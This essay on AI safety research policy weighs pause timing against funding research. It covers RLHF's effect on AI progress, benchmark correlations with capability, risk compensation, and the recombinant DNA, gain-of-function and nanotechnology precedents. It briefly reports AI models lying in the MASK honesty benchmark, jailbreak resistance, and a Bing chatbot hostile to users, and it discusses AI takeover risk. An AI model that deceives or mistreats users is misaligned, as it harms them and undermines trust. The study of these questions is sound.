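Bostrom's late pause does better than an immediate one only if Gan changes two assumptions together. As models improve, safety research has to become three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early has to lose its value for later models. The best time to start the pause then moves to about month nine, but the gain is small, because the remaining risk is 27% instead of 30%. If Bostrom and Gan are both right about their own part of the problem, the best time to pause is some way into development, when models are capable enough to teach researchers something but not yet very dangerous to keep running.

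### Judgments in place of measurements

These precise results depend on imprecise inputs. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the year before a rival catches up are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which is unusually pessimistic. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a 5% to 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes of this kind.

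The productivity of safety research is the weakest input. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculated the research productivity that would produce it, 8.3% a month. That figure is therefore a guess about policy converted into a rate of learning, and 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of it. Gan acknowledges that the scenario's numbers "are not estimates".

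Some of the results change little even when the inputs change a lot. If the full-speed risk is 10% instead of 75%, and the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion, the limits of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the limits fall to 0.50 and 0.59. The loss to customers changes much more, rising from 13% of five-year services to 43%, because they get nothing for four of the five years.

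Nobody can yet tell whether safety research is above or below such limits. Researchers can measure whether a technique makes a model cheat less often on a test, but not how much a month of their work lowers the chance of a catastrophe. They also know little about how well today's techniques will carry over to stronger models, which matters almost as much. If half of early knowledge loses its value, the year-of-study plan requires research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Better measurements could rule out the worst cases, and in Gan's scenario ruling them out would by itself shorten the initial period of study from a year to 7.5 months.

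## Whether risk research can itself increase the risk

Safety research could do harm, although Bostrom and Gan assume in their models that it lowers the risk or, at worst, achieves nothing. A safety technique may make AI more useful and so bring dangerous models sooner. A project that a funder supports as safety research may mostly improve capabilities. A company may also release a partly safe model that it would otherwise have held back. If these effects are large, funding research speeds up the technology, and people who prefer research to a slowdown have to count that as a drawback.

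### Training from human feedback

The most debated case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only learned to predict text can continue a document, but it follows instructions unreliably. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a very large amount of training.

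Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as alignment research. People can recognize a clean floor more easily than they can define one, so training on their judgements avoids some of the trouble with the robot vacuum cleaner. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends the decision to develop the method at OpenAI from 2017. He wanted to show that training on costly human judgements was practical, so that researchers could move on to cases where people can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, which had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, by one bank's estimate.

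In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capability research as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic gave RLHF most of the credit. Christiano thought that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF. In his view, ChatGPT drew so much attention because it was free and easy to use, and because few people had noticed how much language models had already improved.

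Both sides had only weak evidence. Christiano thought comparisons of two OpenAI models from 2022, one with RLHF and one without, suggested that RLHF made a real but modest difference, though the models may have differed in other ways. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which was hostile to some users and, in the critic's view, too badly behaved to be a viable product. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, but that was an outsider's guess.

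Christiano and the critic were closer on the numbers than they first appeared. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that the increase would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly into building very capable systems. Multiplying the two guesses gives an acceleration of 3 to 10 weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had a much larger effect by changing the race between companies.

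Christiano's main argument for the benefits is that researchers have to build the simple solution before they can study how it fails. He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, a buildup of unused know-how that later allows a sudden jump. In his view, people would have kept underestimating the models, then invested even faster once they saw what the models could do.

Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the alignment researchers added nothing, and if not, they caused the acceleration. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, still matters. That is right, but it applies to the harm as much as to the benefit. On these estimates the acceleration was a matter of weeks, which was worth accepting if researchers learned much about alignment from RLHF, but not if the work mainly helped companies sell chatbots.

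### What safety benchmarks measure

RLHF was at least meant to solve a safety problem. Other work may be called safety research without making AI safer than it would have been anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this for benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

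Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. A model that does well on one of these usually does well on the others. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted average of the scores that best captures this shared pattern. This average accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

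| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts, used in research on overseeing stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Fewer social stereotypes | 28.5% |
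| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and by that standard the benchmarks in the first four rows are capability tests too. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. They suggest that companies report such scores to look responsible, and that researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. If so, estimates of how much the world spends on safety research are too high.

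A safety property can correlate highly with general capabilities and still be important. It is good if models stop repeating misconceptions, but if bigger models do this anyway, a grant for it adds little to what companies would have produced on their own. A correlation across models is also weak evidence about any one technique. Researchers can apply two techniques to the same model and see which makes it more truthful, and the result may be a real safety gain. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but observe that people tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. They also call the theoretical tradition in alignment "a counterproductive paradigm", which a study of benchmark scores can't establish.

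How strongly a property correlates with accuracy can depend as much on the measure as on the property itself. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The correlation between calibration and accuracy was 95.5% on one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, but only 20.1% on another. The Brier score also improves when a model is right more often, so it combines calibration with accuracy.

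Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same sensitivity in benchmarks for AI agents. In one, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether they were unsafe. The headline score had a 76% correlation with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 16%. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score. All such correlations call for caution, since an apparent tradeoff between two benchmarks, with a correlation of −64% among seven models, vanished when Wang and colleagues looked at 18.

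In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks and 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. They note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

Some of the researchers behind the 2024 study later built a better test, which measures honesty without rewarding knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts a model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact. The test then poses a neutral question about the same fact to find out what the model believes, and counts a lie if the earlier statement contradicts that belief. A model can score well or badly on this test however much it knows. Across 27 models, the correlation with the computing power used in training was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty,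 so companies were not making their models more honest simply by building bigger ones.

### Releasing a partly safe system

Even research that makes AI safer can lead people to take more risk. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, an effect called risk compensation. *Notes on Risk Compensation* applies this idea to AI with a simple model, without claiming that the effect is large in reality.

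A laboratory chooses how capable a system to release. Call the capability *C* and the amount of safety work that others have done *S*. The chance that everyone survives the release is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), so capability lowers it and safety work raises it. If everyone survives, the laboratory gets a payoff of *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it considers life without AI than extinction. Extinction counts as zero. The laboratory maximizes

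(*C* + *k*)*e*^(−*C*/*S*)

which it does by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, or by releasing nothing if *S* is below *k*. With *k* at 10, the results are:

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability the laboratory chooses | Survival | Survival if a rule limits capability to 10 | Survival if capability above 30 is worth nothing to the laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
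| 40 | 30 | 47% | 78% | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% | 90% | 74% |

In the third column, the chance of survival falls as safety work increases. At first AI is too dangerous to release. Once it is safe enough to be worth the risk, the laboratory releases it and uses every further improvement in safety to add capability. The laboratory is better off by its own standards, but the rest of the world may not be. If everyone else values life without AI at 50 instead of 10, the release in the second row gives them an expected payoff of about 36, less than the 50 they had.

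The last column is more like air travel. If aeroplanes had stayed as unsafe as the Wright brothers' first ones, hardly anyone would have died in crashes, because hardly anyone would have flown. Later safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had very little to gain from using the added safety to fly more recklessly. AI safety research would eventually reduce the risk in the same way if there is a limit to how much a company gains from extra capability, but it is hard to be confident that such a limit is near.

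Overestimating safety increases the risk further. Suppose that *S* is really 20 but the laboratory believes it is 40, perhaps because it relied on a benchmark that measures capability. It then releases a system with a capability of 30, and the chance of survival is 22% instead of 61%. Research that shows accurately how unsafe a system is can therefore reduce the risk even if it doesn't make the system safer.

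*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model, built by the research group Modeling Cooperation with the political scientist Robert Trager, in which competing companies each trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets every company take more risk to beat its rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit. The breakthrough still reduces risk if companies are so reckless that they are already pushing performance as far as they can, since they have no further risk to take. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are careless, and a small advance may help least when they are somewhat careful. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that safety research would increase the total risk, because in the model this would require very restrictive assumptions.

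Safety research may also increase risk by making a product fit to sell. Nobody would buy a household robot that sometimes injured children, so its maker has to fix that fault before it can sell any. The fix leaves any hidden faults in place, and the maker can spend the income on a more powerful robot. This is most dangerous if a system seems safe until it passes some threshold and then fails badly. If failures instead get gradually worse as systems improve, even partial safety work reduces the harm.

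### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, a philosophy paper with the subtitle "A Climb to Armageddon?", take this reasoning to its extreme. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

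1. An AI safety failure will certainly happen. A failure here means an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.
5. Therefore people should not provide the safety measures.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to be close to perfect and would have to keep improving faster than the danger grows. Safety also depends on fallible people and institutions, while a powerful system can do great damage without any precision. In separate work, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend the related claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. These arguments give us reason to expect safety to fail, but hardly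 to be certain that it will.

The faster the potential harm from a failure grows, the more likely safety work must be to prevent failure altogether if it is to be worth doing. Suppose a failure today would do 10 units of harm, and safety work would either prevent failure altogether or delay it until it would do 50. The work is worth doing only if the chance of prevention is above 80%. If the delayed failure would do 15 units of harm, a chance above one third is enough.

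The second premise also assumes that an early failure makes a later one less likely. If the climber falls from four feet and climbs again without chalk, she may still fall from the top. In the example, refusing safety work would then lead to a total harm of 60 (10 now and 50 later) instead of 50. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but we should obviously still save it. They reply that the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself, and admit that such cases are complicated. The argument therefore depends largely on whether a small AI disaster would make people stop. Nuclear accidents did reduce reactor construction, but a company that expects enormous profits might fix the fault and carry on.

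One reader of Cappelen and colleagues objects that the main safety measure people such as Yudkowsky ask for is a halt, which, unlike chalk for a climber, would stop AI from becoming more powerful before it fails. This is a good answer to the third premise. If the argument works at all, it works against research without restraint. Another reader points out that companies are rushing ahead with no promising alignment method. This also weakens the third premise, because a climber who goes up just as fast without chalk gains no height from it.

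### Choosing which research to fund

A funder who takes these dangers seriously can still support safety research but has to be selective. One rule for choosing is differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in a 2002 essay on existential risks. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and it depends more on the order in which technologies arrive than on the overall pace.

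In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors turned the idea into a principle for governments and funders. They distinguished technologies that make another technology safer, technologies that defend people against its harms, and substitutes that provide the same benefit with less risk, such as solar power in place of coal. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues apply similar reasoning to single projects. They want researchers to aim for "differential safety progress", meaning work that improves safety more than it improves everything else. The question of whether risk research increases risk also arises outside AI, for instance when scientists create a dangerous virus to prepare for a pandemic.

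A rough way to apply the principle is to measure both effects in time. If a project brings dangerous models forward by a month, the whole field loses a month of preparation, so the project is worth funding only if it advances safety by more than a month. On the critic's figures, RLHF passes this test if it saved alignment researchers more than about ten weeks.

Suppose a project to detect when a model says something it doesn't believe teaches the field in twelve months what would otherwise have taken thirteen. Suppose also that companies can use the results to sell slightly better products, which brings dangerous models forward by two days. The field still gains about four weeks. These numbers are invented, but the MASK results give some reason to expect a similar ratio, because honesty does not improve with scale and a lie detector adds little to what a model can do. A lie detector could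 also show a company that a model it believed was safe is not.

Applicants might propose to make models answer graduate-level science questions more accurately, arguing that people will need reliable help to supervise superhuman systems. GPQA, the usual benchmark for such questions, had a correlation of 77.7% with capability in the 2024 study, so larger models will probably improve on it without the grant. If the project advances safety knowledge by a week but produces a training method that brings dangerous models forward by three weeks, the field ends up two weeks behind. A better project could use the same benchmark, for example to test whether non-experts can catch the mistakes of a model that the researchers leave unchanged.

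A funder cannot really measure these weeks. It can ask applicants to report how closely their benchmark tracks capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend, and ask whether companies would do the work anyway for profit. Neither helps much with theoretical work, which may have no benchmark and may be useful for almost anything.

### Grants in place of rules

Another worry is that politicians may fund research instead of regulating. A grant provokes little opposition and lets a government say it is acting. Atkinson's 2016 report recommended more money for AI safety and opposed precautionary rules. OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for an alignment team was voluntary, so nobody could enforce it when the company disbanded the team.

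Research on a risk can give governments a reason to delay regulation. In 1980 the United States began a ten-year research programme on acid rain, and for most of that decade the Reagan administration resisted new controls, arguing that the science was unsettled. Congress did not pass strict limits on sulphur emissions until 1990. But research can also lead to regulation. Chemists warned in 1974 that refrigerants such as Freon could destroy the ozone layer, and without that work governments would have had no reason to agree in 1987 to cut the production and use of these chemicals. In AI, Russell and Tegmark first called for research and later supported a pause, so at least for them, research was not a substitute for slowing down.

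We can't tell from these cases what would have happened without the research money. Acid rain controls might have taken just as long, since coal producers and power companies opposed them anyway. The ozone case suggests that research helps most when it can show regulators a specific harm and a specific cause, which is a reason to fund tests of dangerous abilities.

Grants may also achieve less without rules. Modeling Cooperation lists a lack of regulation among the conditions that worsen risk compensation. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly reports that subsidizing the more careful developers in a race does not reliably improve safety unless they are much more careful than their rivals. In the risk-compensation example, raising safety work from 20 to 100 lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 41% if the laboratory can respond as it likes. With a limit on capability, the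 same increase raises the chance of survival to 90%.

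## How three earlier technologies were handled

Acid rain and ozone loss were side effects of products that people had used for decades. Recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and nanotechnology are closer to AI, because people asked for a pause in each while the work was still fairly new. Molecular biologists agreed to a pause on recombinant DNA. The US government paused the gain-of-function research it funded. Governments refused to pause nanotechnology and funded safety studies instead.

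### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was joining DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents, to other DNA. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and is used in most laboratories. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further work with these molecules. He also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

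By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, to put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. The gene worked in the bacteria. Several scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and its president asked Berg for help.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore et al., July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria, and the bacteria might then spread the viral DNA among people. The eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, wrote that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some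 worthwhile experiments might never take place.

The signatories wanted both a pause and research on the risks. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to oversee experiments that would measure the hazards, to develop ways of containing the molecules, and to write guidelines. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Scientists could still put other animal DNA into bacteria, though the signatories warned them not to do so lightly.

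Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine everyone observed the pause. In February 1975, seven months after the letter appeared, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules. In their report on the meeting, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recommended matching the containment to the estimated risk of each experiment.

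NIH turned this into guidelines in July 1976, with two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. At its middle level, on average only one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. Some members of the public also wanted an environmental impact statement, but NIH thought that writing the guidelines had largely served as one.

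NIH also supported experiments to measure the danger. Two of its virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, chose polyoma, a mouse virus, because a tiny dose will infect a mouse, which then produces antibodies that researchers can detect. Their teams put polyoma DNA into weakened *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and later tested the animals' blood. They worked in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and published the results in 1979.

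Mice that received live bacteria with the viral DNA on a plasmid did not become infected. Viral DNA that the researchers had cut free from the plasmid did infect mice when injected. Some injected constructs with two copies of the viral genome end to end also infected mice, though far less effectively than the virus itself. Two biologists, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, objected in *Nature* that officials were too reassured by the experiments, since the infections suggested that recombinant DNA could give a virus a new way to enter an animal.

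More reassuring evidence came in 1977. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that nobody could realistically turn the usual laboratory strain, K-12, into an epidemic germ. Biologists also discovered that many animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot edit out, so bacteria would rarely make working proteins from those genes. NIH eased its guidelines in 1979 and several times in the early 1980s. In August 2026, just over 50 years after NIH issued the guidelines, its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

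Biologists lifted the pause before anyone had measured the danger, because they had a plausible way to contain the molecules, which was one of the letter's two conditions. If they had waited for the polyoma results, the pause would have lasted more than four and a half years. The episode gives some support to both arguments. It supports slowing a risky technology because restraint was achievable and scientists used the time to make the work safer. It also supports funding research on the risks, because most of the research that settled the question took place after the pause, while other scientists were rapidly developing the technology under the guidelines.

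The pause probably didn't prevent an epidemic, since the danger turned out to be small. Nobody knew that in 1974, though, and seven months was a small delay to accept in return for time to write the rules. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg later thought the technology's success might owe much to this early caution. He was judging his own decision, but the rules plausibly reassured the public and made harsher laws less likely.

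### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or kill more of the people it infects. The U.S. Government (2014) paused funding for some of this work while acknowledging that such studies help scientists judge which pathogens could cause a pandemic and prepare for them. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

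The dispute became public over research on H5N1 bird flu, which rarely spreads between people. Two groups altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Akst writes in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that the news in 2012 led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research. Flu researchers adopted it voluntarily, as molecular biologists had done with a moratorium of their own in 1974.

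In 2014, after several safety lapses at American government laboratories, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other scientists called for a halt to the riskiest experiments until they had been properly assessed. The White House announced a pause that October. The US health department's *Deliberative Process and Funding Pause on Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research* describes it as a hold on federal money for studies that make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or better able to spread through the air among mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, and that took 38 months. When it ended, the director of NIH said that it had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had let ten of them resume during the pause.

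The main risk research during the pause was an assessment by Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. It cost $1.1 million, according to *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) presented the results of eight months' work. The firm mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones instead of estimating the chance of a pandemic outright, because nobody had good data on how often people in such laboratories make mistakes.

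Researchers who did try to estimate that chance disagreed by a factor of at least three million. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put it at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year that one laboratory works on a deadly, transmissible flu virus. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have a roughly 1% to 10% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, replied that an infection from his own laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years.

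Lipsitch and Inglesby started from the record of accidental infections in high-security laboratories. Fouchier took similar figures and reduced them for each extra safeguard at his own laboratory, such as vaccinating the staff. That calculation is reliable only if the safeguards share no weakness, such as a careless manager. The same condition applies to several tests of one AI model.

In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) drew on Gryphon's assessment to argue for more research on laboratory accidents. Such work is much safer than the experiments in dispute, because researchers can count how often gloves tear or tired staff skip a step without making any virus more dangerous.

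Gain-of-function research was itself part of the danger it studied. Scientists made a flu virus more transmissible to learn how likely this was to happen in nature. In the earlier option-value example, building at once was worth 40, and waiting was worth 45.5 if research had a 20% chance of detecting a danger. If the research also had a 1% chance of causing the loss of 500, waiting would be worth about 5 less, which would remove nearly all of its advantage. More money for this kind of research could therefore increase the risk, so anyone who argues for funding risk research has to specify which kind.

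The government ended the pause in December 2017 and adopted a framework for reviewing risky projects. A panel at the health department reviewed those likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens before NIH funded them. Only a handful of projects went through this review in its first years. Outsiders could learn little about the reviews, and some officials told GAO, the congressional auditor, that they would support sharing general information about them with the public.

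After the Covid-19 pandemic, some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory, though its origin remains disputed. The Biden administration extended special review to more studies (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). In May 2025, before those rules had been in use for long, President Trump ordered funding agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a stricter policy within 120 days, but the deadline passed without one. A geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor told Reason (2025) that this was "very disappointing".

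The new policy came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could do serious harm to society. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, making it resistant to a useful treatment, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. An independent body must review research that could fall under the ban. Anyone who breaks the rules may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

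The ban also covers mirror organisms. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and they might escape natural defences. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, such as using software to design a new pathogen, unless it involves a country or institution that the government considers a security concern.

Critics mostly objected that the policy was too broad. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that about half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter control, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy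 could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that shutting down these kinds of research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an ASM officer argued that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work. Better facilities would lower the chance of a pathogen escaping, but they wouldn't stop someone from misusing a published method.

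By late 2026 the policy had mostly not been put into practice. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency has set its own requirements. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until mid-November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. In November, when some of the researchers had been waiting for more than a year, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described the projects as paused and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance.

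The 2014 pause was legally binding only on research funded by the US government. Officials merely encouraged other researchers to stop, according to BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014). The 2026 policy has the same gap, so a company with private investors or a laboratory with a foreign grant can carry on. Stopping all such research by American organizations would need further legislation, according to the policy's first footnote. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* raises the same problem with rules on who may buy synthetic DNA.

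This case gives little support to either side. The pause lasted more than five times as long as the one on recombinant DNA, but researchers had no agreed way to measure the danger when it ended. A delay is much less useful without a good plan for using it. Funding more research instead would have included funding the experiments that people feared.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology uses materials with structures up to about 100 nanometres across, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. The most dramatic fear was of "grey goo", tiny machines that would copy themselves until they consumed everything. A more immediate worry was that manufactured particles might be toxic because they are small enough to enter cells, or that long, thin carbon nanotubes might damage the lungs as asbestos does.

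In 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organization, called for a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials while governments set up a way to evaluate the technology. It made its case at length in a report, *The Big Down*, in January 2003. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the matter, and they published their findings in July 2004.

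The two academies thought most nanotechnology posed no new danger, and they saw no case for a general moratorium. They were concerned mainly about free nanoparticles and nanotubes, which people might inhale or factories might release. They recommended a dedicated safety research centre, funded at £5–6 million a year for ten years. They also wanted companies to avoid releasing these particles as far as possible, and a ban on using free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

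No major government stopped production. The British government accepted the argument for research but declined to set up the centre, and in 2007 its science advisers found that it had spent about £600,000 a year on research into the health and environmental effects, roughly a tenth of the recommended amount.

The United States spent more. In 2006 its National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research, devoted about $38 million of its $1.35 billion budget, just under 3%, to environmental, health and safety studies. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington research group, reviewed the individual projects and judged only about $13 million of this, or 1% of the total budget, highly relevant to risk. By 2012 the official share had risen above 5%. These shares are close to the few per cent that safety receives in AI, and in both fields the figure depends on what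 counts as safety research.

The US National Academies reviewed the government's research on nanotechnology safety several times. At the end of 2008, a committee reported that the research strategy lacked a clear vision, measurable goals and a plan for reaching them, and that officials had counted projects with little connection to risk as safety research. In 2012 another committee proposed its own research agenda and recommended separating the promotion of nanotechnology from the oversight of safety research, because the same initiative was responsible for both. A year later it found that there had been progress in some areas but too little in others, and that still nobody had the authority to carry out the whole plan.

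Some of the research was useful. In 2008 a British team injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation like that caused by asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. Manufacturers could therefore reduce the danger by changing the shape of the fibres. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended a limit of one microgram of nanotubes and nanofibres per cubic metre of air, and in 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic.

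People were slower to learn about the risks of some consumer products. For decades, companies used titanium dioxide, which consists partly of nanoparticles, as a white food colouring. In 2021 European food safety experts concluded that they could not rule out damage to DNA, though they had not shown that it harmed anyone. The European Union banned it from food the next year.

Nanotechnology has caused no disaster, so studying it while development continued looks reasonable in hindsight. The feared harms would have appeared gradually, one material at a time, and regulators could withdraw a material that proved toxic. Safety research often came after the products, but this delay matters less for such harms than it would for a catastrophic and irreversible one. A moratorium would have protected some workers, but at 2006 funding levels it would have had to last a long time for the research to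 catch up.

### Why restraint was easier for recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is the only one of the three cases in which a short pause led quickly to rules that most scientists accepted. The circumstances were unusually favourable, and few of them apply to frontier AI.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Nanotechnology | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controlled the work | Scientists and their main funder, NIH | Governments, for work they paid for | Many companies and public funders | A few companies, mostly with private money |
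| Size of the field | Small | Small | Large and scattered | Few leading developers, many followers |
| Whether laboratory tests could measure the danger | Largely | Hardly, and some tests added to it | Yes, one material at a time | Partly |
| Whether a rival gained from restraint | Genentech, to some extent | No clear case | Nobody held back | Likely |

NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding support. The government's share of spending, as used in the formula for the effect of a budget cut, was close to 100%. Congress and several states considered laws in the 1970s, but none passed, according to the National Library of Medicine. In nanotechnology, the American government paid for much of the basic research, but private companies made the products.

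The field was also small enough for its leaders to know one another. Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the main technique, both signed the letter asking colleagues not to use it for certain experiments. A scientist who ignored them would have risked their reputation and probably their next grant. Gain-of-function research is also a small field, but its leading scientists were divided, and some thought their experiments were necessary to protect the public.

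Commercial rivalry came later. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes that the new techniques had no practical application yet, so the pause cost nobody any sales. A year later Boyer helped found Genentech, which set out to make human insulin in bacteria. Its team used an artificial gene, which was exempt from the strict rules for human DNA, and succeeded in 1978. A competing group from Harvard used natural DNA and had to travel to a military laboratory in England for the required containment. Genentech might have won anyway, but the rules affected the contest just three years after Asilomar.

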